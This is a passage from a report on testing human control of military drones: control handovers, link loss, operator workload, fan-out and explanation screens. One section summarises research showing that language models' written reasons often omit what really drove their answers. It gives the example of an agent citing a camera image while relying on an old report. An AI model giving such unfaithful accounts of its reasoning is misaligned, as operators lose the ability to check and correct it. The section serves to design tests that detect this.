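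An operator who receives a drone could do a short version of this by repeating its area, its weapon limits and the time the loan expires before the lender releases control. This might take 15 seconds, which is acceptable for a planned loan but too long for a drone under fire. For urgent transfers, the two posts would need to agree on standard conditions beforehand.

Both posts must also know who has control while the messages are in transit. If the receiver confirms the handover but the confirmation is lost, both posts will believe they control the drone. Extra confirmations do not solve this problem, because the last message can always be lost. It is better for the drone to store the name of the post that controls it, obey only that post and report the name to both. Testers can drop one message at a time and check that exactly one post can steer the drone at all times.

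### Trials with the Ghost Bat

Real transfers of control have taken place in public trials of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia to accompany crewed aircraft. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* reports that in June 2025 one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, an airborne radar and command aircraft, took control of several MQ-28s. The Defence Science and Technology Group, which published the Australian scenarios, helped develop the software.

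A more demanding trial followed in December over the Woomera range in South Australia. An MQ-28, an E-7A and a Super Hornet fighter took off from separate locations. Once they were airborne, an E-7A operator "took custodianship" of the MQ-28 to oversee safety and the engagement (Boeing, 2025). The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 and supplied sensor data. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed that the MQ-28 then fired a missile and destroyed a target drone.

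In Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, the head of Australia's air force says the target was handed off through the E-7A before commanders passed on the authority to fire. Control therefore had at least three parts: custody of the aircraft, responsibility for the target and permission to shoot. A test log should record each part separately, because investigators may find that one person was flying the aircraft while another had approved the shot. Boeing and the Australian government have not released the full control scheme.

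All three aircraft in that trial flew for Australia, so no conflict between national rules could arise. The closest public parallel to the border scenario is the multinational exercise Valiant Shield, which the MQ-28 joined in the western Pacific in June 2026. It flew with US Pacific Command forces, supporting an American experimental unit, according to Military Times' *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut* (2026). Neither Boeing nor the US military appears to have said whose rules of engagement applied or who could recall the aircraft. The exercise is good evidence that allies can fly such a jet together, but it shows little about what they would do at a border.

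### When the radio link fails

When a drone loses its link to the human operator, it takes over control, even if nobody planned the handover. The usual options are to continue the task, circle, return to base or land. Someone must choose among them before the mission, and that choice is a form of command.

A drone's plan for losing its link may still fail in flight. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link after taking off in Maryland and entered restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control about half an hour later, and the Navy blamed a software fault for the drone's failure to return as instructed. Testers should therefore cut the link during real flights as well as check that the plan exists.

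American trials have made progress on the easier half of the problem, where the pilot can still communicate with the drone. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an F-22 pilot used a data link to send an MQ-20 drone on patrols and simulated attacks. An earlier trial used a tablet in the cockpit. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that an executive at General Atomics, the drone's manufacturer, admitted that it is hard to manage a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons.

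ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to one Anduril YFQ-44A and left its software to work out the manoeuvres. According to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*, the Air Force still has to find out how the aircraft copes with electronic interference and broken communications.

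Those tests matter because the Air Force has promised continuous human control. When a YFQ-44A fired an inert missile at a simulated target in July, the service said that an operator has command and control of the aircraft at all times and decides whether to release a weapon (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Nobody can keep that promise through a total loss of communications. The Air Force can still ensure that the aircraft never fires without an order, but it also has to decide what the aircraft should do with an order the pilot gave just before the link failed.

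Drones have cooperated without a link in demonstrations. *GURU* (2026) reports that in DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

Much of the combat evidence from Ukraine comes from journalists and officials rather than controlled tests. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that full autonomy remains rare there. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop, and use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or steer the last part of an attack. Semafor reports that drones increasingly choose their own targets under jamming, which suggests that some go further. The Cipher Brief article also describes a Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, that can destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception. Because Octopus targets other drones, its mistakes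 are less likely to kill civilians than mistaken attacks on vehicles are.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because steering towards a chosen target can turn into choosing one. Suppose an operator marks a truck and the link fails 20 seconds before impact. The truck then drives behind a building, and a similar truck comes out. If the drone follows the second truck, its software has in effect selected a new target. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two. A guided torpedo carries out a decision people made at launch, while an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to making the decision itself. They consider the boundary a matter for expert judgement. A test with two similar trucks would show which side of that boundary a particular drone falls on.

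An enemy with a jammer can choose when the link fails. Jamming can remove the human from the loop if drones gain more freedom to attack when they lose contact, or force the drones to leave if they always go home. For an unarmed drone in the harbour mission, following a boat for ten more minutes is a reasonable compromise. For an armed one, the safer default is to keep watching if it can, but to attack only a target that an operator selected and that the drone has never lost from view.

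A system may also lose its operator while the radio link still works. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week. A test could remove the operator without cutting the link, then measure how long the system takes to detect that nobody is responding.

### Software that takes over from a tired operator

Sometimes the software takes over while the link is working, because it has classed the operator as overloaded. In the different-outcomes scenario of Gaetjens and colleagues, two operators do the same training exercise. Operator A is tired after working overtime and responds slowly. The system rates A's mental workload as high, starts assigning vehicles by itself and shortens its notifications. Operator B is alert, so the system requires B's approval for every assignment.

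Operator A had earlier put several vehicles on low-priority tasks, and the software is not allowed to reassign vehicles that a human has tasked. It therefore sends less suitable vehicles to urgent jobs, and its choices get worse as fewer vehicles remain. It shows each assignment on the screen, but A is busy with a complicated play and pays little attention. By the time A catches up, changing the assignments would disrupt many missions already under way. A lets the missions continue, and several fail. Operator B has a much higher success rate.

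Suppose the operator has put drone 1 on a routine patrol, and an urgent task comes up two minutes away from it. A rule protecting the operator's decisions stops the software from reassigning drone 1, so it sends drone 2 from four minutes away. Another urgent task then comes up one minute from where drone 2 had been, and the only free drone is nine minutes away. The two responses take 13 minutes in total instead of three. The rule made sense while the operator was making all the decisions, but it works badly once the software is making half of them. The operator could prevent this before the mission by allowing the software to take vehicles off low-priority tasks.

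Operator A believes that the missions would have gone better without the software's help. That may be true, but the scenario cannot settle it, because A and B differ in tiredness as well as in how much the software did. Testers would need four groups: tired and alert operators, each with the takeover function on and off. Suppose these were the results:

| Missions completed | Takeover off | Takeover on |
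|---|---:|---:|
| Alert operators | 90% | 90% |
| Tired operators | 70% | 60% |

The gap between A (60 per cent) and B (90 per cent) is 30 points, but the software accounts for only 10 of them and tiredness for the other 20. With other numbers, the software might have helped tired operators even though they still did worse than alert ones. Each operator should do the exercise in several conditions, in varying order, so that differences in skill do not distort the comparison.

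The trigger for a handover needs testing too. If the software takes tasks whenever a workload score rises above 70 and returns them when it falls below 70, an operator near that level could lose and regain the same task several times a minute. Taking tasks at 80 and offering them back at 60 would prevent most of this. The software should also keep doing a task until the operator accepts it back, since an operator who misses the notice may assume the software is still doing it.

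An operator who did not choose the takeover and could not see its effects should not be held solely accountable for the assignments. Gaetjens and colleagues also doubt that it would be fair to penalise someone for being tired.

### A time budget for taking a vehicle back

When a machine gives control back, the first thing to check is whether a person has enough time to use it. Suppose the software detects that a drone is heading for a crane it cannot avoid, and warns the operator 20 seconds before the collision. The operator's response might break down like this:

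| Step | Time |
|---|---:|
| Noticing the warning | 4 s |
| Rebuilding the picture: where the drone is, what it was doing, what is nearby | 12 s |
| Deciding what to do | 5 s |
| Delay on the radio link | 2 s |
| **Total** | **23 s** |

If the command arrives three seconds too late, the operator would become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little control over. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a driver whose car unexpectedly returns control in difficult traffic.

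Rebuilding a picture of the situation takes more than half the total time, so shortening this step could save the most. If the warning opened the drone's camera feed and showed its last order and the reason for the alarm, the average time for this step might fall to 8 seconds and the average total to 19. If response times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, about 40 per cent of responses would still take longer than 20 seconds. For 95 per cent to be in time, the warning would have to come nearly 26 seconds ahead. Testers should therefore report the slow responses as well as the mean.

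The budget also covers only one problem at a time. If two drones raise an alarm at the same moment, the operator will spend the first 21 seconds on one of them, and the other will wait about 40 seconds for its command, even if the operator has noticed both alarms.

Most research on takeovers has been done on cars. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes the time drivers take, the time they have and the quality of the takeover; a driver can, for example, take the wheel in time and then steer badly.

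*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a simulator study with 41 drivers, concentrated on the first seconds after drivers took back the wheel, when the risk is elevated. A military test should likewise continue after the operator's first command. *When Context Dominates* (2026) tests each of two hazards, a pedestrian and a crash ahead, under three secondary-task conditions. Testers could copy this design for drones by testing a navigation failure and an approaching aircraft under light, medium and heavy workloads.

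The figures from cars are probably optimistic for drones. A driver sits inside the vehicle, feels it move and has only that vehicle to think about. A drone operator has to work out which drone is in trouble and may see it through a delayed camera feed.

Sea trials have shown what can happen when people cannot regain control quickly. During a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Testers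 should deliberately stall one vehicle and check that the others keep clear, because the people in charge will be watching the stalled one.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one operator can handle. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The formula is:

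Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 120 / 15 + 1 = 9. While the first drone runs alone, the operator has time to attend to eight others.

This assumes that no drone ever waits. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

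Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 10 seconds of waiting, the result is 120 / 25 + 1 = 5.8, or about 6 drones. The waiting comes partly from queues, when several drones need help at once. It also comes from lost situation awareness, when the operator has not realised that a drone needs help, and this delay can range from seconds to minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulator in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the operator had to replan after unexpected events and sometimes arm and fire the weapons. Including waiting time reduced the number of drones an operator was predicted to handle by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost awareness of the situation. The reduction was 36 per cent even with a highly automated system, in which operators mainly dealt with exceptions.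 More automation should shorten the queues, but operators could still fail to notice when a drone needed attention.

This experiment is among the closest to a takeover involving several military vehicles, but the operators dealt with planned tasks and individual surprises, and there were always four drones. We cannot infer from it what would happen if a dozen drones returned control at once.

Even the corrected formula gives an upper limit rather than a safe staffing level. In the first example, an operator with nine drones would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of nine is 6.3, so this limit also gives about six drones, even before allowing for waiting.

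Measured fan-out varies widely with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in early experiments with simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, cites earlier work that put the limit between eight and twelve. In the search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was only 1.66 for a robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could. The operator who managed 17 mostly simulated vehicles in 2018 was well above most of these figures. A team should measure neglect and interaction times on its own system, separately for normal operation and for each kind of failure.

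An operator who is free 80 per cent of the time may still be unable to help if three robots fail together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots learning to handle objects, estimates that ten robots would keep one shared operator busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The estimate comes from measurements of one robot and assumes that ten would behave the same way. The paper also notes that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

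### Thirty vehicles after a cyberattack

In the Australian team's attack scenario, one operator is managing 30 vehicles when a cyberattack disables the command system. The routes, plays and vehicle assignments disappear, and the operator has to do as much of this work as possible by hand. Thirty vehicles would normally need about 120 people. The operator learned the manual procedures in training but has not used them for months. No help is coming soon, because commanders had considered an attack unlikely. The engineers trying to repair the system lack critical information about components built in other countries. The operator is overwhelmed and the missions go badly.

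Fan-out is of little use here because it assumes that vehicles need attention at different times. If all 30 need a new instruction at once and each takes 15 seconds, the last one waits 7 minutes and 15 seconds. If an unpractised operator needs a minute for each, the last one waits 29 minutes. More training would help, but no plausible amount would cut the wait to the 20 seconds in the time budget.

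The vehicles therefore need a safe response that does not depend on the command system or the operator. Sending them all home at once can create a queue. If all 30 are aircraft that share a runway and one can land every two minutes, only 20 will have landed after 40 minutes. Any of the other ten that have fuel for only 40 minutes will crash. A better plan would stagger the returns by fuel level and send some aircraft to other landing sites. In October 2026 HD Hyundai and Anduril demonstrated an autonomous vessel whose trial included emergency responses to system failures, with people monitoring from shore, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. A useful next test would trigger the same failure in a whole fleet.

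Loss of manual skill is a danger even with a single vehicle. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the pilots had begun a climb that led to a stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude.

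Skills fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A drone operator may similarly remember how to steer but struggle to plan routes or decide which vehicle to help first. Refresher training should concentrate on those decisions.

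Testers can measure how much skill operators lose without practice by switching off the command software without warning for operators who last practised a week, three months or six months ago. They should also vary the number of vehicles, perhaps 3, 10 and 30, because practice may make a large difference with 3 and hardly any with 30. Engineers need a separate test, in which they repair a module from another country using only the documents they would have in wartime.

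The results should limit how many vehicles command assigns to one person. If operators can recover three vehicles by hand while the rest reliably operate on their own, one person might reasonably supervise 30. If the rest cannot, command has to assign fewer vehicles or keep more trained people close enough to take over.

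## Testing whether explanations help the operator

A command system can also fail its operator when every part is working. In another scenario by Gaetjens and colleagues, command orders an urgent surveillance flight when no drone is close. The system recommends the nearest drone and a route, but the operator can see that the drone will probably arrive too late. A more direct route would briefly cross civilian airspace. It is late at night, few aircraft are likely to be flying, and air traffic control confirms there is no problem. But when the operator selects the direct route, COMPACT, the module that checks plans against policy, rejects it.

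The operator suspects a rule against entering civilian airspace but cannot see which policies COMPACT applied. The person who runs COMPACT does not answer. With no time to look for alternatives, the operator approves the slow route, and the drone arrives well after the mission has ended.

The operator's guess may have been wrong. At the 2018 exercise COMPACT also kept vehicles' routes apart, and in their detailed assessment Gaetjens and colleagues mention a policy on relaying communications too. Each possible reason calls for a different response:

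| Reason for the block | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Civilian airspace | Ask the policy's owner to accept air traffic control's clearance |
| Another drone on the same route | Change the altitude or delay one of the drones |
| Loss of the radio relay | Move a relay drone, or ask command to accept a few minutes without contact |

Air traffic control's clearance covers only civilian airspace, and the controller may not know about another military drone. If the operator could force the route through on a guess, the two drones might collide.

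The explanation also has to come quickly. Suppose the drone flies at 120 km/h, so the recommended 60 km route takes 30 minutes and the direct 36 km route takes 18. If the event that command wants to watch ends in 20 minutes, the operator has two minutes to identify the rule and get the problem resolved. A message naming the rule, the stretch of route it affects and the duty officer responsible would take a few seconds to read.

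### What people need to know, and when

Before a mission, operators and commanders need to know how the system works and where it fails. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recommend testing a system under different conditions and telling users where it performs well or badly. For example, software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Users will not always notice. They also worry about language-model products presented as able to do almost anything, because operators are likely to use them for untested tasks.

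The most useful explanation COMPACT could give in advance would be a list of the policies it contains. When COMPACT approves a route, it may have checked the relevant policy and found no problem, or it may not contain that policy. Gaetjens and colleagues ask how an operator would know which is the case.

During a mission, operators have narrower questions about why the system chose a particular vehicle, which rule is blocking them, and how sure the system is. AIM was best at explaining why it had chosen a vehicle, since the operator could look up the reasons and see how it had rated the others. The Provenance module could explain some of COMPACT's actions. Authority Pathway was supposed to show the operator why a step towards a weapon release was incomplete, but operators in 2018 complained that it was sometimes unclear which of several engagements it was referring to. This is dangerous because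 an operator could see that command had authorised one target and fire on another. Each message should show the target's number and highlight the target on the map. AIM could not calculate confidence ratings.

Not every decision needs an explanation. Gaetjens and colleagues draw on *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which recommends an explanation when a decision significantly affects other people, when someone could still contest or correct it, or when there is reason to suspect an error. The blocked flight would meet this standard, but an idle drone's routine patrol rarely would. The explanation should give the factors behind the decision and how much each one counted.

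After a mission, investigators and courts need a record of decisions. AIM used Provenance to track the history of its data, and an evaluation tool called DARRT let observers bookmark moments when an operator struggled. Gaetjens and colleagues think the two together could meet the requirements for recording decisions, although DARRT was built for trials and would need adapting. They also suggest keeping records separate from the command system, so that an attacker who breaks into it cannot easily alter them.

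A provenance record, which shows where a claim came from, can be more useful than an explanation of why the software drew a particular conclusion from it. At Minab, the date someone last checked the school's database entry would have helped a reviewer more than a description of how Maven ranks targets.

### What a machine can truthfully explain

The kind of software limits how good an explanation can be. A rule engine such as COMPACT compares a plan with written conditions. If the route enters zone C and zone C is closed to drones, the engine rejects the route and can report exactly which condition failed. An answer for the operator in the scenario would therefore not have been technically hard to produce, but the system wasn't designed to give one. Explaining a decision is only a little harder when two policies conflict, because the message must also include the policy that was overridden.

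A trained image classifier has no such rules. It combines the pixels using a huge number of numerical weights, and other software has to estimate which parts of the image mattered. One method covers part of the image and records how the result changes. Suppose a classifier gives a boat a 90 per cent chance of being armed. Covering a long object on the deck lowers the figure to 40 per cent, while covering the cabin lowers it only to 88. The object mattered, but the classifier might have matched it to guns or to something that often appeared near guns in the training images. Covering both parts might also have an effect that neither test predicts.

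Some explanation methods are much less informative than they look. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several by replacing a classifier's trained weights with random numbers. Several methods still produced heatmaps similar to the originals, so those heatmaps could not have been showing what the classifier had learned.

Approximate explanations can still expose a bad classifier. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built one that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it at first. After software highlighted the parts of the images the classifier relied on, only three did. The students knew about machine learning and could study several examples at once, so they were more like engineers checking a system before use than an operator with 20 seconds to decide.

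A language model writes its explanation in the same way as its answer, by generating likely text, and the explanation need not match the calculation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

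An explanation is faithful if it matches the real cause of an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured faithfulness in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so an operator should not take detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

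*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, found a more encouraging result. When a hint was so complicated that models had to work through it in writing, their reasoning almost always revealed that they had used it. Written reasoning therefore seems more trustworthy when a model cannot do the task without it. These were 2025 models, so the percentages may not hold for models now in command systems, but testers should not assume that newer models' reasoning is more faithful.

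In a command system, an operator who checks a model's stated reason may therefore miss the real one. An agent might recommend inspecting a boat because of an old intelligence report but cite a recent camera image. The operator checks the image, finds nothing wrong with it and approves the inspection.

Ordinary software can log which documents an agent opened and which tools it used. Testers can rely on this log to see what the model had available, but not what it relied on. To test whether a document influenced the agent, they can remove it and run the task again. If the agent recommends the inspection in 18 of 20 runs with the intelligence report and 4 of 20 without it, the report affected the recommendation, regardless of what the agent's explanation cites.

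### Experiments with operators of uncrewed vehicles

A faithful explanation is useful only if it improves people's decisions. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), by David Gunning and colleagues, reviews a large programme that DARPA announced in August 2016. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need them, and the effort of understanding them could make performance worse. Asking operators whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to test whether it helps them.

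Researchers on uncrewed vehicles usually call this kind of explanation "agent transparency". *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Jessie Chen and colleagues, 2018) divides it into three levels: what the software is doing and planning, its reasons, and what it predicts will happen, including how uncertain the prediction is.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels on people directing several kinds of simulated vehicle. For every mission, the software offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Participants did eight missions at each level of transparency, and the preferred plan was wrong in three of each eight. They were most accurate at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels of information, and they were no slower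 and reported no more workload. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen, the fullest explanations again produced the best performance, but participants took longer to decide.

The type of error probably contributed to this success. The software's plans were wrong because they didn't account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. Someone who knows that information and can see what the software considered has a good chance of spotting the gap. The operator with the blocked route similarly knew about air traffic control's clearance and needed only the name of the rule.

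In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a harder test. On each of 200 missions, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles by travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them. Conditions such as rain could alter these figures. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half of the missions, the screen also showed how the program had calculated each vehicle's scores, and its mistakes were visible there as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

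These are the results for the students who did not also receive confidence ratings:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted right advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

The students made about 82 correct choices per 100 missions without explanations and 86 or 87 with them. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more of the correct advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. They had averaged 84 per cent in practice missions without the program, so its advice without explanations seems to have added little, although they were less experienced then.

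This gain is useful for choosing a patrol drone, but the most important figure for labelling a boat as hostile is how often people accept a wrong label, and that hardly changed.

### When explanations lead people to accept wrong advice

Other experiments have had worse results. Tatasciore and colleagues report that Bhaskara and colleagues found that people given fuller explanations rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from correct advice. The literature review in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* concludes that explanations typically improve people's use of advice, but that some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing with the advice.

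Adding one detail to an explanation can cancel its benefit. Jessie Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software suggested changes of route. One group received only the suggestion, a second also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third got the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. When participants had no other information about the new route, the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Those who were also told the age of the information did about as badly as those who had received no reason.

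Chen and colleagues think participants found the information's age hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared. Command systems still need to show how old their information is, as the Minab strike demonstrates, but a figure alone may not be enough. For the harbour mission, "position four hours old; boat has probably moved" would be better than "4 h".

Experienced professionals can also be misled by faulty AI advice, even when it comes with an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI advice and about 62 per cent of the time with advice from a deliberately biased model. When heatmaps showed that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-rays,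 accuracy was still only about 64 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. Systems like the one in the HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer submarine example may have the same problem, because they rely on a heatmap to alert the user to a mistake.

One likely cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine it. Another is that checking it can take as much work as doing the task alone. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this second idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), where 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers when the maze was difficult and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. For example, an error is quicker to spot in a drawn route that runs into a wall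 than in a paragraph of directions.

Operators' expectations also affect whether explanations help. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned beforehand how reliable the advice would be. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, explanations helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. Operators may therefore stop checking the explanations of a very reliable system and miss its rare mistakes.

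### Explainability or tested reliability

Given such mixed evidence, people disagree about whether a military should require explanations at all. Supporters usually start from the law. The First Additional Protocol obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If commanders know only that software ranked a building first, they have nothing to verify. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons also covers those whose effects people cannot sufficiently explain. Supporters also appeal to fairness, since it is hard to blame an officer for approving a recommendation whose basis nobody could have discovered.

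The opposing view is that a good record in tests matters more than an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London makes this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they were right to, because it did work. Many other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. If an explainable military classifier mislabels five boats in 100 and an opaque one mislabels two, insisting on the explainable one would mean three more errors in every 100 boats, some of which could be fatal.

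This argument is strong if the test conditions match the mission. But unlike a headache treated with aspirin, an enemy can adapt by studying a classifier and changing how its boats look. AI agents also make testing harder. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that a system's possible behaviour is limited enough for a sample to represent it. They conclude that testers can still support narrow claims, such as how a system performs within a defined set of missions, but not broad claims about everything it may do.

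A system's average accuracy also leaves out what is unusual about the case at hand. A system that is right about 98 per cent of buildings may be right about only half of those with seven-year-old records. A commander who has a separate error rate for old records still needs to know how old the record for a particular building is.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for many problems with structured data, such as tables of measurements, a model simple enough to understand can be as accurate as an opaque one. Her argument applies well to choosing a drone by fuel and travel time. Making a simple model as accurate is harder for recognising boats in hazy images, and harder still for summarising thousands of intelligence reports.

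Much of the legal argument concerns the target rather than the software. The duty to verify can be met without understanding how a classifier works, if the commander can look at the image, see when a sensor took it and send another drone. An explanation of the algorithm would not meet that duty if the underlying record was out of date. A sensible standard would therefore vary with the function:

- A system that applies rules should always name the rule that blocks an action.
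- A classifier should come with tested error rates for the conditions it is working in, and let the operator open the original image.
- Nobody should count a language model's written reasons as evidence for a claim, only the sources it links to.

If a mistake could kill someone and there is no time to check the evidence, good explanations would not make up for the missing time. Command should rely on the system in that situation only if tests support that specific use.

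### A test with right and wrong recommendations

To find out whether explanations help, testers need to give operators both right and wrong recommendations. The operators should not know which are wrong. Each operator should work both with and without explanations, on different but equally difficult cases and with the same time limit.

Suppose testers compare two explanation screens for the harbour mission and get these results:

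| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if the system is right 90% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| Screen A | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| Screen B | 85% | 25% | 84% |

Screen A has the best overall score, but it mainly makes operators more willing to agree with recommendations. In 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, operators would accept 60 of the wrong ones with screen A, 40 with no explanation and 25 with screen B. Only screen B helps them distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones. If the recommendations are labels that could lead to a strike, screen B is clearly the better choice, although its overall score is slightly lower.

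For some of the wrong recommendations, the explanation should reveal the mistake, for instance by citing a report that is four hours old. For others, it should look convincing but omit the real cause, as a language model's explanation might. Operators can catch this second kind of error only by opening the original sources, so testers should record whether they do. The explanations for some correct recommendations should contain a harmless slip, as in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, because otherwise operators can pass the test by rejecting anything with a visible flaw.

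Another group should see a message of similar length with no useful information, such as "this option best meets the mission requirements". If these operators accept as much advice as those given a real explanation, the explanation is probably reassuring people rather than informing them. A further group could get explanations only on request, as AIM's operators often did. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used 150 simulated missions to study whether people should choose how much information they see, and testers could adapt that design for a busy console.

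The blocked route needs its own version of the test, because the operator has to question a refusal instead of a recommendation. In half of the runs, the block should be justified because another drone is using the route, and in the rest it should come from the airspace rule even though air traffic control has cleared the flight. Half of the operators see the name of the rule and the other half see only "route rejected". Operators pass if they contact the right person within two minutes when the clearance makes the block unnecessary, and if they change the altitude or the timing when another drone is in the way. If those who see the rule's name challenge more blocks of both kinds, the message has made them more willing to object without helping them judge which blocks are mistaken.

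## Testing whether operators can override the system, and when they should

An explanation of why the software blocked a route is of little use to an operator who cannot unblock it. Overrides take three forms. An operator can reject a recommendation, such as the label "hostile" for a boat. They can stop an action under way, for example by recalling a drone or aborting a missile in flight. Or they can lift a limit, which lets the system do something it would otherwise block.

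Testers have to check each form of override separately, because a button that recalls a drone doesn't unblock a route. Lifting a limit usually requires the most authority, since it lets the system do more.

Operators cannot override some of a system's limits. An AIM operator, for example, chooses from a fixed list of plays, and Gaetjens and colleagues point out that people working without the software would probably improvise when no play suited the situation. An AIM operator would then need manual control of the vehicle or a quick way to build a new play, so a test should include at least one task that no play covers.

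### Consent and veto

A system with a human in the loop needs the human's approval to act, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts unless the human stops it. The two differ most when the human does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or unsure.

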